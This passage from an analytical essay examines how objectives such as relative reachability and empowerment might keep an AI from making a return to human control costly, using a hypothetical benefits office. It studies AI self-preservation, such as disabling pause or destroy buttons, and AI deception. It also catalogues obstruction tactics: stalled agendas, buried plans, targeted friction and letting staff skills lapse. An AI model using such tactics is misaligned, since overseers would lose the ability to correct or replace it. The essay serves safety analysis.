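Rodríguez Arias and colleagues suggest a similar projection for their risk scores, although they have not yet built it into their software. In their example, a regulation score of 0.62 rises by 0.05 a year and reaches 0.77 after three years, so the organisation must reassess the role in year three. But the score would pass 0.70 after about 1.6 years. The protocol checks projections only at one, three and five years, so the organisation would have to rely on its separate quarterly reviews to notice this in time.

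A safety margin doesn't remove the incentive to let processing times rise, and they may settle just below 25 days. That is less harmful, because the office would still usually finish within 30 days. The office can weaken the incentive by requiring a written reason for any substantial rise, even one from 12 days to 18.

The benefits office also has to decide what happens when a measure passes the warning level. The Independent reports that UK government policy on cash calls for a replacement to be in place before a cash machine or other facility closes. The office could likewise refuse to cut a training course until a trial had shown that caseworkers could manage without it.

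Wide margins cost money because the benefits office has to pay for more training or staff. Its current estimate of 28 days is within its limit but past the warning level. The office would have to spend more on readiness each year or accept missing the deadline more than one time in ten.

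## Putting exercise costs into an AI's objective

An office that pays to keep an option usable needs an AI that doesn't drive the cost back up. The AI's designers could include exercise cost in its objective, the quantity they train or program it to increase. Researchers have proposed several formulas that reward an AI for leaving options open, the simplest of which includes only time.

### Scoring how quickly an AI can reach a state

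Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied how to stop an AI from doing needless damage during a task, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. They describe the world as a set of possible states. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies of E[*gᴺ*].

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, *N* is the number of steps taken to get from *x* to *y*, E is the average over chance events, and *g* is a discount factor of at most 1. If the AI never reaches *y*, the score is zero.

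With *g* = 1, a state counts in full if the AI is sure to reach it, however long that takes. With *g* = 0.99 and steps of one day, each day of delay reduces the score by 1 per cent.

| Days to return to human decisions | Score with *g* = 1 | Score with *g* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The undiscounted score measures something close to nominal availability, since the benefits office could take 300 days to return to human decisions and still receive the full score. The discounted score falls as the time to restore rises, but the office's 30-day limit has no effect on it. Once the return takes 300 days, little of the discounted score is left to lose, so the AI has almost no reason to prevent further delay.

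Discounting also favours unpredictable options. An option with an even chance of taking 1 day or 59 days scores (0.99 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.77, which is higher than the score for an option that always takes 30 days, even though the office would miss its limit half the time.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores every cost except time. A state one step away counts as close even if that step is very expensive. They suggest adding a term for the other costs.

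To influence what the AI does, designers subtract a penalty from its reward whenever its actions make states harder to reach. The penalty could simply be 1 − *R*, where *R* is the reachability of some baseline, the state with which the designers compare the present one. But that penalty is already at its maximum after one irreversible act, so an AI that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the losses over all states *s*:

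penalty = average of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(now; *s*), 0).

The zero in the formula means that gains don't cancel losses. This suits an option-preservation mandate, because the AI can't make up for blocking the return to human decisions by making something else easier. The average is less suitable. If the return slowed from 28 days to 60 and nothing else changed, its score would fall by 0.21, but the penalty in a world of 1,000 states would rise by only about 0.0002. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about. For the office, that would mean putting a large weight on the options named in the mandate.

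### Choosing the baseline

The AI's behaviour also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares.

The first is the starting state, meaning the state when the AI began work. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person while the AI went to a goal square nearby. An AI with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because once somebody eats it, the starting state can't be restored. For the same reason, an AI that compared the benefits office with how it was on the day the AI was installed might obstruct caseworkers who wanted to retire.

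Another possible baseline is inaction, meaning the world as it would be if the AI had never acted. With this baseline, the AI left the sushi alone, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But in a second test, which rewarded the AI for saving a vase from falling off a belt, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. It did this because the vase would have broken without the AI, so leaving it intact would have been a change from the baseline.

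Stepwise inaction compares the present with what would have happened if the AI had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed effects, the designers project both situations forward, assuming the AI stays idle. The penalty counts each action once, so the AI gains nothing by undoing its good work later.

The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability. In the third test, the AI could reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it.

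| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |

With the simpler penalty, 1 − *R*, the AI pushed the box into the corner with every baseline. Without discounting, relative reachability also worked well with the inaction baseline, because taking the vase off the belt was reversible and so carried no penalty. A designer who wants the penalty to account for time therefore needs the stepwise baseline.

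However, the stepwise baseline has a serious gap because it doesn't penalize the AI for harm that would also happen if the AI did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling it. Similarly, suppose that the claims wait when the office's AI is idle for a day. The caseworkers miss a day of practice whether or not the AI works, so the AI isn't penalized for their loss of skill, even if they lost it because the AI has been deciding the claims for three years. To count this loss, the designers would need a baseline in which caseworkers decide the claims whenever the AI doesn't.

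### Whose abilities the formula measures

Reachability takes the maximum over policies, so it assumes that whoever acts will always make the best possible choice, and it ignores the know-how people would need to find that choice. If the caseworkers had forgotten how to decide claims, the option would still score well as long as some perfect sequence of instructions would let them do it.

The formula also measures what the AI can reach, which Heitzig and Potham (2026) criticize in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. An AI that calculated reachability from its own abilities would use something like the benefits office's 12-day estimate for a return with the AI's help, and would count no loss if the 28-day estimate without AI grew longer.

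Designers could instead measure a person's influence over the world. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced one such measure, empowerment, in 2005. It is the amount of information, in bits, that someone's actions can carry into later states. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies an objective of this kind to assistants built on language models. But influence may be useless to the person who has it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an AI maximising empowerment can prefer an interface that controls many irrelevant details to one that lets the person reach every goal they might have. The office's managers would have plenty of influence in this sense if they could set the colour of every screen but couldn't change who decided the claims.

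### Scoring what people could achieve

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the AI estimates *V*, the probability that a person would achieve a goal if they tried. It does this for each goal the person might have, so it doesn't need to know which one they actually have. The person is modeled as boundedly rational, which means they sometimes act from habit and otherwise tend to choose better actions but make mistakes. They may also be wrong about what other people will do. The calculation can therefore include know-how and some kinds of friction, such as social norms.

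The person's power, in bits, is

*W* = log₂ of the sum of *Vᶻ* over all goals.

With *z* = 2, two options certain to succeed give a score of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If the second succeeds only half the time, the score is log₂(1 + 0.25) = 0.32 bits, and if it succeeds one time in ten, 0.01 bits. An option that usually fails therefore adds almost nothing to the score, so this score tracks practical availability much more closely than the undiscounted reachability score does.

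A *z* above 1 makes the AI prefer reliable options. The case for exactly 2 is mainly mathematical. A person who can choose freely among *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits, and with *z* = 2 a person whose outcome is pure chance among *k* has −log₂ *k* bits, so the scale is symmetrical. This symmetry doesn't show how much reliability a benefits office needs.

In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham discount the probability of success over time, so that slow success counts for less. Suppose the office has a 90 per cent chance of returning to human decisions in 60 days. With a discount of 0.99 a day, this counts as 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.49. A 65 per cent chance of returning in 28 days also gives 0.49. The AI would treat the two as equally good, although the office would never meet its 30-day limit in the first case and would meet it about two times in three in the second. The formula has no separate term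 for money, which matters only if the AI's model of the world includes running out of it.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and part of the grid. Only the AI could use the key. It didn't know where the person wanted to go, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result shows that an AI can learn to give a person more options without guessing what the person wants. But the simulated person followed the same model of behaviour that the AI relied on, so the test could not reveal mistakes in that model.

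For a group, the AI adds up 2⁻ᵂ over everyone and tries to keep the total low. Someone with 1 bit adds 0.5, and someone with no choice adds 1. If two people have 1 bit each, the total is 1, and taking away one person's choice pushes it above 1 however much the other gains. Each person's choice is less protected in larger groups. If three people have 1 bit each, the total is 1.5. If one then loses all choice and the other two rise to 2 bits, the total is still 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so the AI would be indifferent, and any further gain for the two would make it prefer the change.

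Designers can strengthen the protection by multiplying *W* in the exponent by a larger number. If 10,000 claimants each start with 1 bit, protecting one claimant's last choice against any gains to the others would take a multiplier of just over 13, according to a result in the 2026 paper. The benefits office would need a multiplier of about that size to stop its AI from sacrificing the few claimants who read poorly.

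### How many options to offer, and how often to ask

An AI that only counted options would offer as many as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that their score is highest at a certain number of options, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. If a person picks the right one of two options 90 per cent of the time, and each added wrong option is as tempting as the first, their chance of picking the right one of *k* options is 9 ÷ (8 + *k*).

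| Options offered | Chance of choosing the right one | Score (*z* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 bits |
| 4 | 75% | 1.17 bits |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 bits |
| 20 | 32% | 1.05 bits |
| 100 | 8% | −0.53 bits |

The AI would offer eight options. That is better than offering a hundred, but the person would still make the wrong choice 44 per cent of the time. The benefits office wants its option to work nine times in ten. To get that reliability from this score, the designers would have to raise *z* to 5, and the best menu would then have only two options.

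The score can also justify some friction. In another example, a person orders one of two actions and gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. The AI can ask for confirmation, which prevents mistakes but takes time. With the same discount of 0.99 per step, the AI in the 2025 paper asks twice before obeying, while the one in the 2026 paper asks once, because the later formula also discounts for the time the first attempt takes. A formula that weighs mistakes against delay is useful, but a director who has to confirm an order might reasonably object that such a small modelling choice doubles the number of confirmations.

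### An AI that plans for its own failure

An AI can raise a person's power by helping them, and the person may come to depend on the help. Heitzig and Potham propose to discourage such dependence by having the AI assume that it may stop working at any step. The AI then has a reason to leave people with abilities they can use without it.

A simplified version of their formula illustrates this. Suppose the AI could do everything for the office, which would then have 16 attainable goals while the AI worked and 1 if it failed. It could instead spend some of its time training caseworkers, which would give the office 8 attainable goals with the AI and 4 without it. For one person or body, 2⁻ᵂ is 1 divided by the effective number of goals, and the AI's objective favors low values of it.

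| Assumed chance of failure | AI does everything | AI trains caseworkers | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.063 | 0.125 | Do everything |
| 5% | 0.109 | 0.131 | Do everything |
| 10% | 0.156 | 0.138 | Train caseworkers |

The choice changes at a failure chance of 1 in 13, or about 8 per cent. Assuming that the AI might fail seems the most useful idea in either paper for an option-preservation mandate, because it rewards the AI for making itself easier to do without. But the result depends heavily on the assumed chance. Heitzig and Potham suggest a failure rate per step greater than 1 minus the AI's discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, that means assuming a chance of failure above 1 per cent every day. Most office software is more reliable than that, so the designers would be making the AI plan with a figure they believed to be wrong.

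They also propose a second assumption, that the AI may become corrupted and start trying to reduce people's power. This assumption would discourage the AI from arranging things so that a corrupted version of it could do great harm.

Without such assumptions, the score may let the AI accumulate know-how that people lack. In an example in the 2025 paper, the AI opens a series of boxes containing switches, and only the AI can read the labels on most of the switches. It hands over the ones that people can read and keeps the rest, because passing them on would delay opening the next box. Similarly, an AI working in an office might explain the simplest office rules and keep the difficult ones to itself, without any aim of gaining power.

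### Keeping the off switch out of the score

The option to return decisions to humans is an option to switch the AI off, and the score is most likely to conflict with the mandate over this option. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help.

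The AI may disable even the pause button if people would lose too much while the AI was off. In one example in the 2026 paper, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI and 90 without it. The AI leaves the pause button working only if it expects the chance of the person pressing it to be below about 1 in 11 at each opportunity. The more the person depends on the AI, the lower this limit gets. An office that had lost its caseworkers would find the return harder to carry out, and its AI would have more reason to prevent it.

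Relative reachability can cause a similar problem. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the AI could disable an off switch to make sure it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only losses did not prevent this, presumably because staying on left more states within reach. Penalties that counted any change did prevent it, but they can also discourage useful improvements.

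Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that an AI's refusal to pause is undesirable, since the AI refuses only when doing so increases their measure of people's total power. That argument is weak in the case of the benefits office, which may want to stop using the AI because it no longer trusts the AI's estimates. The designers should protect the ability to switch the AI off with a separate rule that no gain in measured power can override.

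The score can also reward deception. In a worked example in the 2025 paper, it makes sense for each of two people to cooperate only if they expect the other not to. If both hold accurate beliefs, one is certain to succeed and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the AI lets each wrongly believe that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance. The second outcome scores higher because it is more equal. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between people's beliefs and the AI's predictions, which would help only if those predictions were good.

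### Why the office must still measure for itself

The score depends on the AI's model of people. Suppose staying with the AI is certain to succeed, and the model gives the office a 90 per cent chance of returning to human decisions if it tries. Leaving time aside, the score is log₂(1 + 0.81) = 0.86 bits. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the correct score is 0.32 bits, but the AI's overestimate gives it little reason to pay for more training. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" from models that are convenient but inaccurate, and call for independent experts to attack the whole approach in search of failures. They also expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, which an AI might reduce by pursuing the score too hard, so they would have it favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest.

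The list of goals can be misleading too. Suppose it contains 100 report formats and the return to human decisions, all certain to succeed. If the AI blocks the return but adds two formats, the number of attainable goals rises from 101 to 102, and so does the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that an AI with this kind of objective could game the choice of its goals, and they do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself. The office should draw up the list itself and put a limit on each important option, so that extra report formats can't make up for the loss of an important option.

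Records of what people achieve would be a better check than the AI's predictions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring the power people retain with two figures from interaction logs: how often people achieve the goals they pursue, and how often they would achieve them by chance. The office could do this for claimants who ask for a caseworker, but not for its own return to human decisions, for which there are no logs.

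The office needs to try the return, or parts of it, with its own caseworkers and replace the AI's estimate of *V* with the success rate it finds. If the AI predicted success nine times in ten and the caseworkers succeeded only five times in ten, the office should correct the model before it trusts the score again. Asking people whether they like the AI wouldn't replace this test. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found that users gave higher ratings to those with more potential to disempower them.

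## How an AI could raise exercise costs while an option stays formally open

An AI can leave in place every rule, contract and record that lets people do without it, and still make doing without it much harder. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. The AI's objective, or score, leaves out part of the exercise cost.
2. The AI scores better if people keep relying on it.
3. The AI can affect the part of the cost that its score leaves out.

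If all three are true, the AI can raise its score by making the option harder to use, and the score includes no penalty for doing so.

Suppose the benefits office scores its AI on the number of claims it decides correctly, with a penalty if a return to human decisions would take more than 30 days or $3m. The score doesn't account for friction. If the office goes back to human decisions, the AI decides no claims and scores nothing. The AI also drafts the agenda for the board that would have to approve the return. A crowded agenda that keeps pushing the item to the next meeting would protect the AI's score, as long as the office didn't count the wait toward the 30 days.

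### Paying for part of the work

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts between people. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered workers with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected this to make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't cover.

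In their model, a worker divides a limited amount of attention between tasks. Up to a point the worker doesn't mind working, and will split that time however the employer asks. The model then covers a contractor who is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her if he gives those no attention at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. (They consider only contracts in which pay changes in a straight line with measured performance.)

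Suppose the contractor is willing to work 10 hours a day, and the value of the job is the hours he spends on detail multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. With a fixed fee, he follows the owner's request to spend 5 hours on each, so the value is 5 × 5 = 25. With a bonus for speed, he may work 14 hours, but he spends them all on speed, so the value is 0 × 14 = 0.

A second version of the model is closer to the benefits office. A worker produces goods with a machine that belongs to the employer, who can't measure how much the worker wears it down. A bonus for output leads the worker to neglect the machine, so the best employment contract again has no bonus. A contractor who owns the machine can have a strong bonus, because he bears the wear himself. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why fast-food chains typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentive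 pay, while franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales. The office's ability to return to human decisions is like the employer's machine, because the AI's work wears it down and the office bears the loss.

The fixed fee has no good equivalent for an AI, because designers have to score something in order to train it. Other remedies in the paper carry over better. An employer can restrict what workers do when she can't measure their performance, and she can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The office could therefore keep the AI away from the training budget and the board's agenda, and make one of its managers responsible for keeping the return possible.

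The conclusion also depends on whether the tasks compete for attention. If explaining claims to trainees made the AI's own decisions more accurate, a reward for accuracy would encourage training too.

### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove two theorems about an AI with an incomplete score. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the score refers to only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute has a minimum. The AI keeps changing the world to raise its score, which either reaches a maximum or rises without limit.

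According to the first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its minimum, however much people value it. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something that the score counts, so the state wouldn't be final.

The second theorem is about whether people end up worse off, since a low value for one attribute might be outweighed by gains in the others. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of welfare *u*, the possible states with welfare of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set.) Under this assumption, the AI eventually pushes welfare below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that harm isn't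 guaranteed without this assumption.

Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes, only two of which are included in its score. Two attributes are enough for the benefits office. Let *p* be the AI's performance on claims and *r* the office's readiness to return to human decisions, both at least zero. Limited resources keep *p*² + *r*² at or below 100. The office values *p* + *r*, but the score includes only *p*.

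| Performance (*p*) | Readiness (*r*) | Value to the office (*p* + *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The office benefits at first because it gains a lot of performance for a small loss of readiness. After 7.1, further losses of readiness outweigh the gains in performance, and the office ends up worse off than it started. Managers who watched only *p* would see it improve throughout.

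In this example the AI gains nothing from people's reliance on it. Readiness falls because maintaining it uses resources that could go towards performance. Neglect can therefore happen without the second premise, as long as the score omits readiness and the AI can divert resources from it. The second premise matters for obstruction because it gives the AI a reason to make the return harder even when leaving it alone would take no resources.

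The second theorem fits the office less well than the first. Once returning is impossible, readiness can't fall any further, so the office's loss has a limit. The severity of that maximum loss depends on how much the office needs to go back.

### Where the argument fails

An AI that gains nothing from the managers' reliance on it has no reason to keep them from leaving. This would be the case if its designers scored each claim separately and the score didn't depend on how many claims the AI receives next year. The company that supplies the AI may still want to keep the managers from leaving, and may choose which version to sell with that in mind.

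Designers can also reward reliance by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses scores that give some credit for an intermediate step as well as for the goal. In its main example, an AI that maximises its average score stays at the intermediate step indefinitely, because reaching the goal would commit it to a long period without reward. The benefits office would be rewarding such a step if it counted staff logins as a sign that the AI was useful. The paper's example proves that a small scoring error of this kind can have serious effects, but not that it usually does.

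The argument also fails if the score covers the whole exercise cost with the right weights, since raising any part of the cost would then lower the score. Such coverage seems out of reach for unwritten know-how and social pressure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest instead making the AI leave every attribute the score omits exactly as it was, so that any gain in the score would be a real gain. But they admit that it is hard to make an AI preserve many things that nobody has listed.

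Finally, the AI might stop raising its score before it does harm. In the table, an AI that stopped at 7.1 would have served the office as well as possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting how hard an AI optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can also keep gaining by regularly replacing the score with one that covers what currently matters most. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how often the score is replaced, and lowers omitted attributes only to raise those in the score. Without the second condition, people can guarantee themselves nothing better than zero gain, by switching the AI off immediately.

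Regular reviews also require that people can still change the score or turn the AI off, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. At the benefits office, turning the AI off means going back to human decisions. If that has already become much harder, the managers may notice the problem at a review but be unable to do much about it.

### How the costs could rise at the benefits office

The AI could add delay without changing any procedure. Suppose it runs the office's computer jobs and gives priority to new claims. The job that exports old claim files for the caseworkers then takes five days instead of finishing overnight. If retraining can't start without those files, the office reaches its service floor on day 33 rather than day 28, and misses its limit.

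An AI could also make the work more complex. It can apply far more rules than a person can remember, so it might split housing claims into 60 categories instead of 6 to make its decisions slightly more accurate. Caseworkers who had to apply all 60 might manage 40 claims a week instead of 50, which would use up the office's whole margin of 40 caseworkers.

The trained staff could disappear gradually. When caseworkers retire, the AI recommends leaving their posts vacant to save money. It gives the remaining staff the simplest claims because they finish those fastest, so they get no practice with difficult ones. The colonoscopy study suggests that even experienced people may lose some of their skill within months. Caseworkers could lose skill even if the AI only decided claims, because they would decide fewer themselves.

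Other organisations may come to depend on the AI. The housing department replaces the caseworkers' letters with a data feed from the AI, and the operators of the payment system and the telephone line do the same. Each connection speeds up the service. To return to working without the AI, the office must persuade all three to restore their old ways of working, and any of them could delay the change.

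An AI can discourage someone from using an option without saying anything false. If the director asks what a return would involve, the AI could send 40 pages of accurate risks, with the plan for managing them on page 38. The director is then unlikely to ask again. A one-page plan that listed the same risks in order of importance would give her no more information, but it would make the option much easier to consider.

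The AI could also add friction only for the people most likely to use the option. It handles the office's correspondence, so it may be able to predict which claimants will ask for a caseworker and which managers will propose going back. It could ask only those claimants for an extra document, or put only those managers' requests in the slowest queue. Averages across all claimants or managers would hardly change, even though the option had become much harder to use for the people who wanted it.

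### Intent and by-products of efficiency

Most of these changes save money or improve the service, so an AI might make them without aiming to keep people from leaving. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that whole institutions could lose control of their AI in this way. The institutions bypass human deliberation because they treat it as slow and expensive, and then lose the people who could do it, even though officials keep their formal powers and citizens still vote.

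In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards, such as a right to contest decisions. These numbers depend on the equations and settings Sahoo chose, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict when it would happen. Sahoo recommends protected budgets for long-term work and requiring people to make some decisions themselves, and accepts that both are inefficient. Under these recommendations, the benefits office would pay caseworkers to decide some claims every week, even though the AI could decide them more cheaply.

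The right remedy depends on why the AI leaves posts vacant. If it does so only to meet a savings target, exempting caseworkers from the target should solve the problem. If it does so to make a return less likely, it may respond to the exemption by cutting training instead. The managers would then have to remove all its influence over the option and stop relying on its reports about how hard a return would be.

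A case between the two could arise if managers gave higher ratings to reports that made them feel good about having adopted the AI, and its designers trained it on those ratings. The AI could then acquire a habit of belittling human caseworkers without planning anything. The habit would persist after the managers changed the savings target, but the AI wouldn't switch to a different method if they blocked the belittling.

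Auditors can test for intent by having the AI choose between two training timetables that cost the same and disrupt the service equally, only one of which keeps caseworkers in practice. An AI pursuing only savings would have no reason to favour either. If it repeatedly chose the timetable that let caseworkers fall out of practice, the office should worry. Choosing the better timetable would be less informative, because an AI that recognised the test could do so to pass.

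### When the AI simply gets better

Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent while the caseworkers' stays at 5 per cent. On 8,000 claims a week, returning to human decisions would once have added 80 errors and would now add 320. The managers will be much more reluctant to go back, but people could disagree about whether the AI has raised the cost of exercising the option.

One answer is that the AI's improvement hasn't raised the cost of returning. The return still takes 28 days and $2.6m and reaches the service floor. The office has gained a better alternative and can still do everything it could before, so its freedom hasn't shrunk even on Carter and Kramer's view, which counts combinations of actions. Counting improvement as a cost would also create a bad incentive, because the AI could keep the measured cost low by deciding claims badly.

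Improvement also changes what going back to the old system requires. Claimants get used to quick and accurate decisions, and a director who brought back 320 errors a week would have to defend herself to the ministry and the newspapers. The ministry might raise the service floor from 8,000 to 9,500 decisions a week because the AI had made that seem normal, and the office would then need 190 caseworkers instead of 160. Or the ministry might cut the office's budget by the amount the AI saves, including the $3m reserve.

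The first answer seems right about the improvement, and the second about these consequences. An auditor should count a higher floor, a smaller reserve or more pressure on the director as an exercise cost, but not the AI's lower error rate. The office can limit the problem by keeping the floor where the drafters put it unless somebody changes it openly and pays for the extra caseworkers.

The auditor also needs both error rates, because the difference alone can be misleading. A gap of 4 percentage points could mean that the AI makes errors in 1 per cent of claims and the caseworkers in 5 per cent, or that the AI is still at 4 per cent and the caseworkers now make errors in 8 per cent. In the second case the office has lost know-how, and the option has become harder to use.

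### Apple and the rules for large platforms

Companies have long had reasons to make leaving difficult, and some laws now address this. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires very large digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to let people install rival apps and move their data elsewhere, among other duties. Article 13(6), which Prighter's *Article 13 Anti-circumvention* reproduces, forbids gatekeepers from making these rights "unduly difficult" to use, including by presenting choices in a non-neutral way or designing an interface that subverts people's free choice. It also forbids them from giving worse service to people who use their rights.

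The clause would be a good model for an option-preservation mandate because it applies to the difficulty itself and doesn't require proof of intent. At the benefits office, it would forbid the AI from making the page about asking for a caseworker hard to find, or from paying claimants late because they had asked for one. But the clause doesn't quantify "unduly", so the office would still need to set its own thresholds.

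The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the Act's first two years of full operation, describes rights that people have but struggle to use. Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, no longer require app developers to use their payment services. Several developers want to offer an alternative, but report that other contract terms still prevent them. Alphabet has also offered rival search engines a licence to use its search data. The rivals were interested in the data, but hardly any accepted the offer.

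Before the Act, iPhone users could download apps only from Apple's App Store. Apple then allowed other stores in the EU, but users had to go through many screens to install one from the web. Epic Games' *Apple's Improved 6-Step Install Flow Proves That Scare Screens and Deceptive Design* reports that in July 2025 Apple cut the process from 15 steps to 6, removing a warning and a point at which users got stuck in the phone's settings. According to Epic, the share of users who gave up while installing its store fell from about 65 per cent to about 25 per cent.

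Epic runs the store and accuses Apple of breaking the law, so it has an interest in these numbers. The European Commission repeats them but cites Epic's post, so its review doesn't independently confirm them. The figures also compare two periods without a control group. Still, the share of people who completed the process rose from 35% to 75%, which would be a large change even if Epic had exaggerated somewhat.

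Small losses at each step are enough to produce a result like this. If the same share of users gave up at each of the 15 steps, that share would be about 6.8 per cent, because

0.932¹⁵ ≈ 0.35.

With the same loss at each step, about 34 per cent of users would give up during a 6-step process. Cutting the number of steps could therefore account for most of the fall in the share who give up, from 65 per cent to 25. The remaining steps would also have to be easier, losing about 4.7 per cent of users each. But the losses were probably uneven. The warning and the dead end may have driven away many more people than the other steps, in which case removing them mattered more than shortening the process.

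If returning decisions to humans required 15 approvals, each with an independent 93 per cent chance of being granted, all 15 would be granted only about one time in three, even though no single approval would look like much of an obstacle.

Apple says the extra steps protect users from the security risks of apps from outside its own store. The Act permits security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Some MacRumors commenters took Apple's side, including one who had worked in a phone shop and remembered older customers accidentally signing up for services that added $5 a month to their bills. Epic's figures count completed installations, so they don't show how many of the users who gave up were wise to do so. Still, security justifies a clear warning much better than it justifies a dead end in the settings. In April 2025 the Commission told Apple that, in its preliminary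 view, the company was breaking the Act, and a year later the investigation was still open.

### Cancelling Amazon Prime

A US case has more evidence of the company's intent. In June 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of signing people up for Prime, its subscription service, without their consent and of knowingly making it hard to cancel. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic. The law firm Katten's *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement Highlights Ongoing Focus* describes the alleged process as four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, with discount offers and reminders of Prime's benefits. Katten considered the evidence about cancelling much stronger than the evidence about signing up.

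Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) adds that clicking a button marked "End Membership" didn't end the membership until customers had confirmed three more times. The law requires a "simple" way to cancel, and the judge found before the trial that the parties still had a genuine dispute about whether this process was simple.

No court ruled on the question, because Amazon agreed to pay $2.5bn in September 2025, two days after the trial's opening arguments. According to the FTC, that comprised a $1bn penalty and $1.5bn for customers. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that the company admitted no guilt and said it worked hard to make both joining and cancelling "clear and simple". Amazon also cited the value Prime offers its members, which may well explain why many of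 them stay, but not why people who had already pressed the button had to confirm three times.

The FTC also obtained internal documents that it says show Amazon executives and employees knowingly discussing the problems with enrolment and cancellation. An auditor of an AI may have no such evidence, since the AI might never write down its reasons, or might write down misleading ones. But an auditor could have counted the pages and clicks without Amazon's documents.

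### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

There is some evidence of AI products doing something similar. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied chatbots that people use for company. A user can close the app at any moment, so the option to leave is always nominally available, but the chatbot can still make leaving unpleasant.

The researchers had an AI play a human user and chat with six companion apps. After the companion had replied four times, they sent it a farewell, such as a remark that the user was about to log off, and recorded its answer. They collected 1,200 answers, 200 from each app, and people sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. These include implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot, pressing the user to answer a question, and carrying on as though the user hadn't said goodbye.

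This case is more like the benefits office than Apple or Amazon, because software produced the obstacle during a conversation rather than a designer laying it out as a series of screens. The study shows that companion apps use these tactics, but not why. The apps' makers may have asked for the tactics, or training for longer conversations may have encouraged them. The chatbots may also have picked them up from human writing, in which people often object when someone leaves. Because an AI played the user, this part of the study couldn't measure how the tactics affect real people.

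None of these cases involves an AI under an option-preservation mandate. Apple, Amazon and the companion apps all stood to gain from keeping users, and nobody had given their software the job of keeping it easy to leave. The prediction that an AI with such a mandate would raise exercise costs therefore rests on the incentive argument and on analogy. The mandate might prevent this, or it might only shift the obstruction to costs it doesn't measure. Based on the two theorems, we would expect the second outcome if the AI pursued its score hard enough.

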